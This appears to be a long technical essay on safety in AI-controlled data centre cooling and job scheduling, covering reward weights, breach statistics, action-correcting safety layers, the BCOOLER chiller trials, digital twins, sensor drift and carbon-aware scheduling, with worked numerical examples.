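Suppose a room has one fan and one sensor, β₁ is 1, and the reward includes only the fan and cold-aisle terms. Slowing the fan from 0.9 to 0.7 of its maximum cuts f³ from 0.729 to 0.343, which raises the reward by 0.386. If this also warms the aisle from 1 °C below the threshold to 1 °C above it, the unweighted penalty rises by 1.0. With β₂ at 0.2, the breach reduces the reward by only 0.2, so the total reward rises and the controller learns to slow the fan. Raising β₂ to 0.5, with the threshold unchanged, makes the penalty larger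 than the gain from slowing the fan, so the controller learns to keep the fan running faster.

Adding up the penalties from all sensors creates another problem, because cooler air elsewhere can offset a hot spot. Suppose one sensor goes from 1 °C below the threshold to 3 °C above it, while fifteen others each cool from 1 °C below to 2 °C below. The first change raises the unweighted penalty by about 2.7, and the others lower it by about 2.8 in total. The overall penalty therefore improves slightly, even though one rack is now overheating.

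Zhan and colleagues set each weight to one divided by the average size of its term in the historical data, so that all the terms have a similar scale. In the one-fan room, if the fan had run at 0.9 speed and the temperature had stayed 1 °C below the threshold, β₂ would be about 2.3 times β₁, which is six times the ratio of 0.386 needed to prevent the breach. The method is convenient and gives a cautious result here, but the weight depends on how staff used to run the room, not on what an outage would cost. A room kept 3 °C below the threshold would get a temperature weight more than six times as high, even if its servers were less important.

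They also tried multiplying β₂ by five and by ten in a small test room with 22 servers. The temperature stayed below the threshold in every six-hour run, and cooling energy differed by less than 6% with no consistent pattern. They conclude that the reward needs little tuning. However, all three values of β₂ may have been high enough to prevent breaches, in which case the test shows little about what happens when the weight is too low.

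### What 2,000 hours without a breach can show

The production trial took place between January and December 2024 in two rooms running a video-sharing website at a large commercial data centre in China. The operator first let the AI system control four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Zhan and colleagues recorded no breach of a safety or operating limit during the trial.

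The 14–21% energy saving, measured against the existing controls, covers only the air-cooling units inside the rooms. In one room, these units' energy use fell from 6.0% of the servers' consumption to 4.85%, a saving of about 1% of what the servers used. Chilled-water pump speeds and water temperatures stayed steady when the AI system took over, which suggests that it didn't simply shift the work to the chillers. The largest savings, 20–21%, come from the only reported runs with every unit under AI control, which lasted 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other. Those figures compare autumn operation with a few hours in May, but before-and-after records from the same days also show a clear improvement.

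Having no breaches in 2,000 hours is reassuring, and the true rate may well be zero, but the count alone can't rule out a breach every four weeks. If breaches happen at a constant average rate of q per hour, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is exp(−2,000q). That chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.0015, or 13 breaches a year. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate a clean trial would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. For the 79 hours of full control, the upper bound is about 330 breaches a year.

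The bound shrinks slowly. It takes three years without a breach to show, with the same confidence, that breaches happen less than once a year, and 75 years without a significant outage to show that the chance of one is below 4% a year, roughly the survey rate given earlier. Running the controller in many halls at once would shorten the wait if the halls are similar. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but breaches are more likely in heatwaves or after equipment fails, so a trial that included neither would provide little evidence about the risk in those conditions.

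The temperature records are better evidence than the count. In a 14-day run with four units under AI control, cold aisles stayed below 25 °C, as they did in the following two weeks under the old controls. In a separate two-day comparison, the AI system made the cold aisle slightly cooler while using less energy, by running fans more slowly and opening water valves a little wider. This is good evidence that the old controls wasted energy, but it also means the trial seldom, if ever, tested what the controller does when saving energy requires a warmer room. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not be enough to ensure safety in some conditions, and suggest methods that treat limits separately.

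### Correcting an action before it breaks a limit

One such method lets the controller propose any action, then changes those that would break a limit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, with data centre cooling as a main example. They object to penalties because a controller has to break a limit many times before it learns not to. Instead, they train a simple model on past data to predict how each action will change the temperature in the next step. If the predicted temperature is above the limit, software makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back within the limit.

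Suppose the air is at 26.2 °C, the limit is 26.5 °C, and each percentage point of fan speed changes the next reading by 0.05 °C. The controller proposes slowing the fan by 10 points, which would take the air to 26.7 °C. The software allows only 6 points, which keeps the predicted temperature at the 26.5 °C limit. The software calculates this using a Lagrange multiplier. Because the model is so simple, it can find the multiplier with one line of arithmetic instead of adjusting it gradually.

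The method prevented breaches throughout training on simulated tasks in which an object had to stay within boundaries. Ullah and colleagues describe a data centre study in which a controller learned from existing controls and its actions were then corrected. This reduced temperature breaches far more than penalties did, and still saved substantial power. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines similar corrections with tests in a digital twin, a computer model of the facility. BCOOLER, the learned chiller controller described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, searches only among actions that it predicts will stay within limits. All these methods depend on their predictions.

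### The case for strict priority

Even a perfectly enforced limit allows some risk, and some harms seem too serious to trade for energy at all. The argument for always putting safety first has three premises:

1. Some outcomes, such as a death in the plant room, are worse than losing any amount of energy savings.
2. No energy saving justifies raising the chance of such an outcome, however slightly.
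3. If two plans carry the same chance of it, the one that uses less energy is better.

It follows that a controller should compare plans by risk and use energy only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises this by combining the second premise, which it calls "Safety First", with standard assumptions about consistent choice. It proves that no single score can represent such preferences, however large the penalty. The controller needs two numbers: the chance of staying safe, which it must compare first, and the expected benefit if it does stay safe.

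Most people would accept that a death is worse than any electricity bill, but it doesn't follow that no saving justifies any added risk. Standard decision theory assumes continuity, which implies that a small enough chance of disaster can be worth taking for a definite benefit. Operators routinely make such trade-offs. For example, sending a technician to repair a valve that wastes energy exposes that person to a small risk of injury, yet few people would rule out the repair.

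Strict priority still has advantages. With any finite weight, a large enough saving can outweigh a higher risk of death, and someone under pressure to cut costs can lower the weight. Strict priority avoids both problems because it uses no weight. Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under conditions similar to those for ordinary rewards, strict priority has one fixed policy that is best from every starting point. A limit on an average may instead require the controller to randomise, much as the multiplier alternated between plans B and C.

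### The objection that risk can always fall further

Plan A uses an extra 1 MWh a day to lower the risk from 0.012% to 0.010%. That prevents one shutdown in 50,000 days, or about 137 years, at a cost of $4 million. If a plan E used 15 MWh and lowered the risk to 0.0099%, strict priority would require it. If starting a spare chiller, and then another, lowered the risk further, strict priority would require that too. Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the controller would almost never compare their energy use. Taken to its conclusion, strict priority on preventing overheating would require the operator to switch the servers off, because that would remove the risk.

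Liebeskind and colleagues tested three control methods in the simulated house, each with twelve weights on temperature breaches and then with a version that allowed none. The energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour outside the comfort range rose about a hundredfold as the settings approached the strictest version. Compared with the highest weight, that version used 7% more energy with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the building, and about 30% more with learned controllers. It reduced breaches by 11–43%. Discomfort in a house is a mild harm, and the exact figures won't carry over to a data centre, but the pattern of needing more energy for each further gain in safety probably will.

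Errors in the estimates make the problem worse. Nobody can measure the difference between a 0.0100% and a 0.0099% daily risk, so a controller that puts safety strictly first would often choose between plans based on noise in its model.

Strict priority for safety still allows changes that reduce both energy use and risk, such as spreading the load across more variable-speed fans or making colder water in winter. But it rules out every saving that adds any risk, however small the risk and large the saving. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that strict priority suits only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

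### Safety as a threshold to meet

The usual reply is to give safety priority only until it is good enough. The controller first minimises the larger of R(x) and a threshold δ, then minimises E(x) among the plans that tie. Every plan with a risk below δ counts as equally safe, so ties are common and the controller can save energy. With δ set to 0.1%, it picks plan B.

On an ordinary day, the threshold version gives the same answer as a probability cap. They differ when no plan can meet the threshold, for example in a heatwave with one chiller out for repair. The threshold version then selects the safest plan available, while a strict cap has no solution and engineers need a separate rule for that case.

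Training a controller this way is harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods had no guarantees and sometimes never reached their goal. Standard reinforcement learning evaluates each step by what can happen afterwards, but when a threshold applies to a total, the right action also depends on how much of the allowance the controller has already used.

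The reply also contradicts the premise that no saving justifies any added risk. Below the threshold, the controller will accept more risk for any saving, however small, so it tends to use up the whole allowance. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and that choice implies a dollar value for preventing a shutdown. An operator who sets it at 0.1%, and so runs plan B, in effect values preventing a shutdown at more than $13,000 but less than $4 million.

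That range may be too low. In the earlier illustration, an outage cost $50 million across everyone affected, and at that price a weighted objective picks plan A. A weighted objective that counts the full cost of an outage can therefore be safer than a threshold. Using both avoids the worst faults of each. The threshold caps the risk however large the savings, and the weight discourages the controller from taking all the risk the threshold allows.

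Engineers can use the existing controls to help choose the threshold. Yang and colleagues require a learned controller's accumulated safety cost to stay, at every moment, within a set margin of what a trusted rule-based controller would have accumulated. If the old controller would have accumulated 10 degree-minutes of excess heat in the hall by noon, a margin of 10% plus 0.01 for each five-minute step would allow the new one about 12.4. They prove that their method stays within the margin in every run, provided that engineers know how sharply the plant can react to changes and that the old controller recovers steadily from disturbances. The approach suits plants whose past operation was acceptable, but it carries over any risks that nobody had noticed.

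One controller can treat different harms differently. Operators usually know what temperatures their equipment can tolerate, so a limit with some margin suits temperature. The loss from a service interruption depends on how long it lasts and who relies on the service, so a weight suits it better, backed by a limit for the worst cases. Danger to people has the strongest case for priority, and hard limits on the system's own actions can often provide that priority without any estimate of risk. For example, operators can block the software from switching off smoke detectors or restoring power to a circuit that a technician has isolated, however much energy that would save.

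## When safety limits are incomplete or predictions are wrong

A hard limit gives no protection if nobody thought to specify it, and a predicted limit fails when the forecast is too optimistic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of both problems. It describes BCOOLER, the chiller controller mentioned earlier, which DeepMind and Google developed with Trane, a supplier of building controls. The method closely resembles the one Google uses to cool its own data centres, but the trials took place outside data centres, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

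### How BCOOLER chooses an action

BCOOLER controls twelve settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. It has to respect 59 hard limits on its own actions. It also has to respect 24 predicted limits, which depend on forecasts, on conditions in the plant such as the temperature of the chilled water. Luo and colleagues considered penalising breaches in the objective instead, but found it very hard to get anyone to give specific penalty values.

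Every five minutes, the controller goes through four steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the action limits.
2. Ten neural networks forecast the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 conditions would reach. The networks share a design and a set of data but start from different random weights, so their forecasts differ.
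3. For each condition with an upper limit, the controller averages the ten forecasts and adds their standard deviation, which measures how far they spread around the average. If the total is over the limit, it discards the combination.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest energy forecast, again adding the standard deviation, which favours settings with well-known effects. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but less certain combination to gather data. Even these experiments have to pass step 3.

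The networks retrain every day on the latest data, but their 15-minute forecasts are too short for some decisions. Chillers at these sites could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one was safe only if the rest could carry the load for that long. Luo and colleagues therefore left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules.

### Illustration: an uncertainty allowance

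Step 3 adds an uncertainty allowance, which grows when the forecasts disagree. Suppose a hall has a 27 °C limit and the controller is considering four plans. The last column is calculated as if forecast errors follow a bell curve as wide as the spread of the networks' forecasts.

| Forecast and standard deviation | With one standard deviation | With two | Chance of exceeding 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
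| 26.2 ± 0.3 °C | 26.5 °C, passes | 26.8 °C, passes | 0.4% |
| 26.5 ± 0.3 °C | 26.8 °C, passes | 27.1 °C, fails | 5% |
| 26.7 ± 0.3 °C | 27.0 °C, passes | 27.3 °C, fails | 16% |
| 26.5 ± 0.6 °C | 27.1 °C, fails | 27.7 °C, fails | 20% |

The plans at 26.5 °C have the same average forecast, but only the one on which the networks agree passes. BCOOLER uses an allowance of one standard deviation, which would leave a 16% chance of a breach for a plan that only just passes. That may be acceptable for the temperature of a shopping centre, but an operator would want a larger allowance for a limit that protects servers, and would have to give up some energy savings to get it.

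Even the 16% holds only if the networks' disagreement is a good measure of their error. Ten networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor can agree closely and all be wrong. *Reduced-Order Models* (2026) describes a model of air temperatures in a research data centre, which researchers checked by changing the real cooling units and comparing the results with its predictions. The model's stated uncertainty was a few percent, but only for conditions within the range of its training data. A heatwave or a failed pump can easily push conditions outside that range.

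Searching through so many options also makes the controller more likely to choose one whose forecast is wrong. Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 combinations would overheat the hall, and the forecasts catch 99.9% of them. The other 50 would still be classed as safe. Warmer settings usually use less energy, so those 50 tend to rank near the top, and the controller may well pick one. Forecasts that look accurate on typical settings can therefore be much less accurate on the settings the controller chooses. Checking the chosen settings with a separate model would catch some of these errors.

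### How large the allowance should be

A fixed allowance for forecast error is hard to set in halls of AI chips, whose heat output can jump within milliseconds while chillers and pumps take minutes or longer to respond. Suppose forecasts are accurate to within 0.3 °C on a quiet night but only to within 1.2 °C when a large training job is about to start. An allowance of 0.3 °C is too small for the start of the job, and one of 1.2 °C wastes cooling on quiet nights.

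*Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that is more or less conservative depending on conditions. It starts from past forecast errors and allows for plausibly worse ones. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected cost in the worst of those cases, while limiting the servers' average temperature across the most extreme few percent of outcomes. When the job queue and electricity prices are steady, it allows for a narrower range of errors.

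In simulation, the controller had almost no overheating during extreme jumps in workload. Caution raised its operating costs, but by 13.7 percentage points less than for a standard controller that always plans for the worst case. However, this approach relies on software to detect when caution is needed. If a training job starts without first appearing in the queue, the allowance will be at its smallest when the heat arrives.

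### What the BCOOLER trials found

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and the ordinary rule-based controls ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the ordinary controls beforehand. Alternating days is a much stronger design than comparing one season with the next, as in Google's 2018 account.

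BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days with a high load, most equipment was already running near its maximum, which left BCOOLER fewer options. The average saving therefore comes mainly from easier conditions, not from the days when a plant has the least margin.

BCOOLER stayed within its predicted limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controls did. The trials show that it saved energy without obviously worse control, but they don't show that its forecasts prevented every breach. Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand changes less in Google's data centres than in buildings that fill and empty with people. That would make a data centre easier to control in one respect, but a breach there could do far more damage.

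### Limits that are missing, contradictory or too tight

Building managers can usually tell whether a particular situation is unacceptable, but they had never needed to list every such situation in advance. Luo and colleagues drew up the 83 limits over many discussions with the managers and Trane. Some limits were complicated. One capped a temperature using a formula that combined six other values, some of them sensor readings and some chosen by the manager.

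A missing limit can go unnoticed under ordinary controls because they never go near it. For example, BCOOLER often saved energy by cooling the chillers with colder water than the ordinary controls used. Many chillers run badly if that water is too cold, but a manager could easily forget to mention the minimum temperature if the old rules had never let the water reach it. Optimisation makes such gaps more dangerous because the controller will use any energy-saving setting that no limit forbids.

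One precaution is to treat the range of past operation as a temporary limit and have an engineer approve each extension. This reduces savings at first, since the best settings may lie outside that range, but it means an engineer considers each unfamiliar setting before the agent applies it.

Limits can also be too strict. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the ordinary controls, and several times found that the latter had taken a better action that BCOOLER's limits ruled out. In other cases both controllers broke the same limit, and Trane helped to correct it. If the ordinary controls often break a limit, it may be badly written, but the plant may also never have been as safe as people assumed. Before relaxing the limit, an operator needs a reason based on what the equipment can tolerate, not just evidence that breaches are common.

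### When no permitted action exists

Sometimes BCOOLER's limits ruled out every combination of settings, and the ordinary controls took over while engineers looked for the cause. The right response depends on why the limits ruled out every option.

Safety limits can contradict each other. Suppose one rule requires two pumps whenever the load exceeds 500 kW, and another forbids using the second pump while a technician is working on its chiller. Both are sensible, but together they leave no permitted action if the load exceeds 500 kW during that work. Engineers can find many such conflicts in advance by checking the limits against a year of records, about 105,000 five-minute steps, and listing every step with no permitted settings.

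In other cases, every option fails only because the forecasts are too uncertain. Rule-based control is then a reasonable choice because it relies on current readings rather than forecasts. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, the study of the Frontier supercomputer, cites a 2014 finding that, in buildings, simple rules outperformed model-based planning once model uncertainty exceeded about 67%.

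The hardest case is a plant that cannot provide enough cooling, like the simulated Frontier plant when its pumps were already at full capacity. Handing control to simpler software would not have increased the flow. The controller should then choose the settings that provide the most cooling, alert staff, and ask for less computing work in the hall.

Operators should also decide in advance which limits the software may override. In the Frontier study, the software can change pump flow by at most 50 kg/s every ten minutes, to avoid pressure surges in the pipes. It ignores this limit if a jump in computing load would otherwise push the water above 42 °C before the flow could increase enough. This is reasonable because the researchers set the flow limit conservatively and the pumps can respond much faster. It would be dangerous if a pipe might burst at 50 kg/s. Engineers therefore need to know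 what each limit protects and how much safety margin it has, rather than always putting temperature first.

### When sensors drift or disagree

Temperature sensors slowly lose accuracy. Luo and colleagues describe cases in which a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to 45 °F, the highest value allowed.

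The correction saves energy, but it is right only if the main sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water was already at 45 °F and the correction raises it to 47 °F, over the limit, while every check on the main sensor still passes. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor can also cause trouble, because the learned request for 47 °F then produces 47 °F water. The networks retrain daily, but one new day is a small part of their data, so they may take a while to adjust. Maintenance staff should be able to tell the controller about such changes, or return it to the standard settings until the networks have adjusted.

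Combining several sensors helps with sudden faults. Suppose five sensors in an aisle read 24.1, 24.3, 24.4, 24.6 and 60 °C because the last one has failed. Their mean is 31.5 °C, but their median, the middle value, is still 24.4 °C. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used medians of nearby sensors for this reason when they tested a learned controller at Google. But the median would also be 24.4 °C if the last sensor correctly read 33 °C because one rack was overheating. A controller can use the median to adjust cooling, but alarms need to respond to the highest plausible reading.

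An electricity meter provides an independent check on the cooling water readings, because servers turn nearly all their power into heat, which the water should carry away. If servers draw 1 MW and 40 kg of water flows past them each second, the water should warm by about 6 °C. If the temperature sensors show only 5 °C, about 160 kW is unaccounted for, and either a sensor or the flow meter is probably wrong.

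While staff find out which reading is correct, the controller should act on the one closer to the safety limit. Overcooling a hall for an afternoon does little harm compared with overheating it. The controller should also stop learning from the doubtful readings, or the fault will distort its later forecasts.

### Learning by experimenting on a live plant

Ordinary controls keep a plant so steady that their records show little about the effects of other settings. BCOOLER's networks at first forecast energy use well without using the settings, because weather and load explained most of the variation. Standard accuracy measures didn't reveal the problem. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time in the model, such as switching from two chillers to one at low load, and comparing the forecast with what they expected from expert knowledge and past data. Even after they fixed most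 of the problem, the networks still gave wrong forecasts for changes to some settings, including the number of pumps. The team then trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although about ten times as much was available from the ordinary controls.

Lazic and colleagues faced the same problem on a Google server floor. For three hours, their software made random changes to the fans and water valves of a live data centre. It kept each fan and valve setting within a range based on past operation and capped how far it could move every 30 seconds. Under comparable conditions, a controller using a model built from a week of ordinary records cost about 7% more to run than one using a model built from those three hours. Each controller ran for only about a day, so the figure is rough. Compared with the existing controls, the new method could save about 9% of the floor's cooling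 costs, partly by running the floor slightly closer to its limits.

The experiment shows that a controller can learn how a plant responds on a normal day from a few hours of careful testing. That testing can't cover a heatwave, a failed pump or a sensor that drifts over months, and Lazic and colleagues say that rare conditions and drift may call for further experiments. But experiments are risky for customers, who gain little from them. It's reasonable to allow small changes well inside the known range when all spare equipment is working and staff are watching, but not to switch off a pump at random to see how hot the hall gets.

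Knowledge of unsafe conditions therefore has to come mostly from models. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* fits a model to records of safe operation and uses it to estimate what would happen at unsafe temperatures. The software then corrects unsafe actions much as the method of Dalal and colleagues does. This avoids overheating a hall to collect data, but it leaves the model untested in the conditions where its accuracy matters most.

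### Testing actions in a digital twin first

A digital twin is a simulation of a facility, updated with live data, so software can test an action on it before the plant carries it out. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* describes a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba that does this. The platform stores several learned controllers, and each proposes settings for the current conditions. The twin simulates every proposal. If a proposal would break a limit, the software changes it to the nearest settings within the limits. The software then selects the best proposal, and an engineer can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious one.

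In a digital twin of a real data centre, learned controllers used less cooling energy than standard rules. One that controlled the air temperature and fans saved about 3.1%, and one that also controlled the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. The second controller made the water colder, which took more chiller power but saved more than that in pumps and fans. Air entering the servers stayed between 18 and 27 °C throughout.

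All these results come from the twin. Nobody has shown that the real plant would save 4.09%, or that its air would have stayed within the limits. After calibration, the twin's average error against past records ranged from 0.5% to 2.9% across six quantities. For total plant power, it was 1.86%, nearly half the claimed saving. Some of that error would affect the old and new controls equally and cancel out, but the rest might not.

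The six quantities are averages or totals, such as the average temperature of air returning from the hall, so a twin can predict these accurately and still miss a single hot rack. Ullah and colleagues cite a study with better calibration, in which an automatic method brought models of production halls to within a degree of sensor readings. But a one-degree error would still use up a plan's entire safety margin if that margin were one degree.

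### When the twin is wrong too

*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common gaps in models of working data centres. The equations may be right but lack accurate numbers for something like a particular fan's power curve, or they may leave out an effect, such as heat coming through the walls. Engineers can fill some gaps with sensor data, but a running data centre produces data from only a narrow range of conditions.

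If the same digital twin is used to train a controller and then to test it, the test can miss errors that the twin introduced in training. Suppose a check catches nine in ten dangerous actions. Two independent checks would let through one in a hundred, but two checks that use the same faulty model may let through one in ten. The second check would then increase confidence without catching anything more. A good test needs a separately built model, or at least sensor data not used in training.

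The Frontier study shows how easily a test can become circular. Its records listed the heat from each part of the machine, but these values were calculated from water temperatures and flow, using a fixed value for the water's heat capacity. If Jadhav and Liu had used the same value to predict the temperatures, they would have reproduced the records almost perfectly without testing their twin. They noticed this and used a standard engineering value that was 6% lower. The twin then predicted return water 0.5–0.9 °C too warm, which is an error on the safe side. Predictions that were too cool by the same amount would use up to a third of the three-degree margin they left below the equipment limit.

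Changes to the data centre can also suddenly make an accurate model wrong. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of going from 10 to 15 servers per rack, which raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kW. In a 40-day test with two changes to the equipment or the service-level agreement, conventional learned controllers needed several days to retrain, during which temperatures were as much as 4 °C outside the agreed range. DCoPilot instead trains in advance on a range of simulated conditions and generates a new controller as soon as something changes, which kept breaches close to zero. The method relies on interpolation, so it can't be assumed to keep breaches this low for a rack denser than any it trained on.

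Operators can detect some of these errors by comparing forecasts with later readings. If the allowance is one standard deviation and the spread is accurate, about 16% of readings should exceed the forecast plus the allowance. If 40% do, the forecasts are too low or the allowance is too small, and the controller should return to more cautious settings. With a forecast every five minutes, such a shift would show up within about a day.

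This comparison can't test a forecast about a failure that hasn't happened. Before the Dutch outage described earlier, a twin that wrongly counted the alternative cooling source as available could have matched every temperature reading until the pumps stopped. Operators can only know whether a spare chiller will start by starting it regularly, and they should update the twin whenever it fails to start.

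## Scheduling computing work: which jobs may wait

A cooling controller has to remove whatever heat the servers produce, but a job scheduler can change when and where they produce it, because many computing jobs can run later or on other machines. Moving jobs can save a lot of energy, but it also reduces the safety margin, often in ways that temperature readings don't show.

### Five ways to save, and the margin each uses

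The simplest method is to delay jobs. Waiting doesn't reduce the work, so it saves energy only if the job needs less of it later, for example because cool night air lets the chillers stop. More often, operators delay jobs to use cleaner or cheaper electricity. Bostandoost, Lechowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Carbon Reduction of DAG Workloads*, calculated the best possible schedules for batch jobs, which run without a user waiting for each result. These schedules cut carbon emissions by up to 25% on average without making the jobs finish later, and allowing twice the time nearly doubled the saving. On a mix of different servers, though, the low-carbon schedules could use more energy than the most energy-efficient ones.

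Delaying a job leaves less time to finish it before its deadline. It also uses up spare capacity later in the day, when the postponed work runs on top of the usual load. *Carbon Explorer* (2022), a study of data centre design, notes that an operator may need extra servers for those hours.

Moving jobs to another site helps if that site has cooler weather or more efficient equipment, but it uses up spare capacity there that other sites may need as backup if they fail.

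Packing jobs onto fewer servers saves the power that idle machines draw. Suppose four racks each hold ten servers, and a server draws 200 W when idle and 500 W at full load. At a quarter load, each rack draws 2.75 kW and all four draw 11 kW. Moving all the work to one rack and switching off the rest cuts the total to 5 kW, but that rack gives off 82% more heat than before. Ullah and colleagues report that the resulting hot spots reduce the saving.

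Packing can also put every copy of a service behind the same power supply. Google Cloud describes clusters in which each backup generator powers a different part, so three copies in one part could all fail if its generator did. Operators can forbid this with a hard limit on placement if the software has an accurate map of the power circuits. At the Dutch site described earlier, one row of equipment didn't match its intended layout.

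Capping a processor's power makes it run more slowly. If a 20% cut in power makes a job take 10% longer, the job uses 12% less energy, but if it takes 30% longer, it uses 4% more. The slowdown also leaves a job less spare time before its deadline, or makes a live service respond more slowly when it is busiest.

Finally, a scheduler can send jobs to the racks that are easiest to cool, which lets the operator supply warmer air to the whole hall. This uses up those racks' temperature margin. If they are cool because they stand beside one cooling unit, more of the work then depends on that unit.

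### Google's hourly limits

Google runs the production scheduler mentioned earlier, which sets hourly limits on capacity a day ahead. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) explains that the limits don't affect live services such as Search. Flexible jobs, such as video processing, wait in a queue when their cluster reaches its limit. The software also counts the cost of each cluster's daily peak power use, because minimising carbon alone could crowd work into the hours with the cleanest electricity and require more machines.

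The hourly limits must add up to enough capacity for the day's work, with an allowance for forecast error. Google aims for flexible work to fall short on no more than one day a month. If a cluster's demand comes close to its total limit for the day two days in a row, the software stops shifting work there for a week. A separate constraint caps the probability of reaching a load that could trip circuit breakers.

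For two months in early 2021, Google measured the effect rigorously by choosing at random each day which clusters to control. At the campus the study reports, average power fell by a modest 1–2% in the highest-carbon hours. In one cluster with predictable demand, flexible work fell by about half on a selected day and power by 8%, but other clusters had too little flexible work to make a difference. When Google allowed deeper and longer cuts, the total flexible work done in a day fell slightly. Radovanović and colleagues suggest that some jobs tolerated less delay than assumed and that others moved to different clusters.

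### A worked schedule

Suppose a hall can supply 10 MW to its servers and has three classes of job. Live services must run at once. Deadline jobs need 6 MWh by the end of hour 3, and flexible jobs need 5 MWh by the end of hour 4. If d(h) and f(h) are the power given to deadline and flexible jobs in hour h, and c(h) is the carbon emitted per MWh, the scheduler solves:

minimise Σ c(h) × (d(h) + f(h))

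subject to live(h) + d(h) + f(h) ≤ 10 MW in every hour, with both deadlines met

The last three rows of the table show the combined power that each plan gives to deadline and flexible jobs.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Carbon from these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon per MWh | 500 kg | 450 kg | 300 kg | 200 kg | |
| Live services | 6 MW | 7 MW | 6 MW | 5 MW | |
| Room under the cap | 4 MW | 3 MW | 4 MW | 5 MW | |
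| Run at once | 4 MW | 3 MW | 4 MW | 0 | 4,550 kg |
| Lowest carbon | 0 | 2 MW | 4 MW | 5 MW | 3,100 kg |
| Lowest carbon with a reserve | 3 MW | 3 MW | 2 MW | 3 MW | 4,050 kg |

The lowest-carbon plan fills hour 4 with flexible jobs and hour 3 with deadline jobs, then puts the remaining 2 MWh of deadline work in hour 2. It emits 32% less carbon than running everything at once, uses the same energy and meets both deadlines.

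Suppose a chiller fails at the start of hour 3, and the operator lowers the cap to 8 MW for the last two hours. That leaves 5 MWh for work other than the live services. The run-at-once plan has only 4 MWh of work left and still finishes on time. The lowest-carbon plan has 9 MWh left, so 4 MWh will be late.

The third plan keeps 2 MW free in each of the last two hours and meets every deadline despite the failure. It still emits 11% less than running the jobs immediately, but keeping the reserve loses about two-thirds of the carbon saving. A scheduler limited only by the cap and the deadlines will choose the second plan, because its goal gives no value to spare time. Operators who want the reserve have to add it as a limit.

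### Long waits that averages hide

Some learned schedulers have an objective that penalises waiting, but this doesn't always prevent very long waits. Guillen-Perez, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Control of Geo-Distributed Datacenters by Distilling Numerical Experts into Adaptive LLM Agents*, simulated three sites, in Germany, Chile and California. Their learned scheduler's reward rose when jobs finished and fell with carbon emissions, breaches of service-level agreements and time in the queue. They compared it with a rule that sends all work to whichever site has the cleanest electricity.

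The learned scheduler emitted 7% less carbon than the rule, but it breached agreements on slightly more jobs (1.56%, against 1.33%), and its longest delay was over 18 hours, against less than two for the rule. A language model that the researchers trained on the learned scheduler's decisions breached agreements on 1.15% of jobs, and its longest delay was about six hours. Agreements should limit the longest wait as well as the share of late jobs, because otherwise a scheduler can delay a few jobs indefinitely.

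Wang and Nguyen (2026), in *EA*, trained a controller in simulation to schedule jobs, put servers to sleep and run the cooling. In simulation, it used 16.2% less grid electricity than an earlier learned controller. They then ran it on real machines at a small solar-powered data centre with two racks of servers, where a job got stuck. At first, the room also often passed 32 °C in the hottest hours, above its 30 °C threshold, until they added a better temperature model to the training.

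Later, one job needed eight processor cores and never got them, because smaller jobs kept taking the free ones. The controller responded to the missed deadline by releasing more jobs. That was the right response in the simulator, which held back other work when a large job got stuck, but on the real machines it made the problem worse. In a separate simulation, with a deadline as long as the training period, every controller learned to run no deferrable jobs, because postponing them brought no penalty before training ended.

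Neither study shows that learned schedulers generally save more energy than rules of thumb. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which reported energy savings range from 2% to 89% for machine learning and from 5% to 90% for rules of thumb.

### Work that nobody is waiting for

The value of backups, security updates, log storage and monitoring depends on what goes wrong while they are postponed. They look like ideal work to postpone because no customer is waiting for them, whereas a customer whose own job gets stuck eventually complains.

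A Google outage in June 2019 shows how such a mistake can spread, although it involved ordinary automation rather than AI. Google Cloud (2019) explains that the jobs controlling its network in some regions had a setting that let maintenance software stop them, and a bug let the software do so in several locations at once. The network ran normally without them for a few minutes, then lost much of its capacity. The disruption lasted up to 4 hours and 25 minutes. Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools relied on the same congested network, and they had to rebuild configuration data that was lost when the jobs stopped.

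Google responded by making the cluster software reject any request to stop such jobs in several places at once, whatever its source. This hard limit would work equally well on an AI scheduler.

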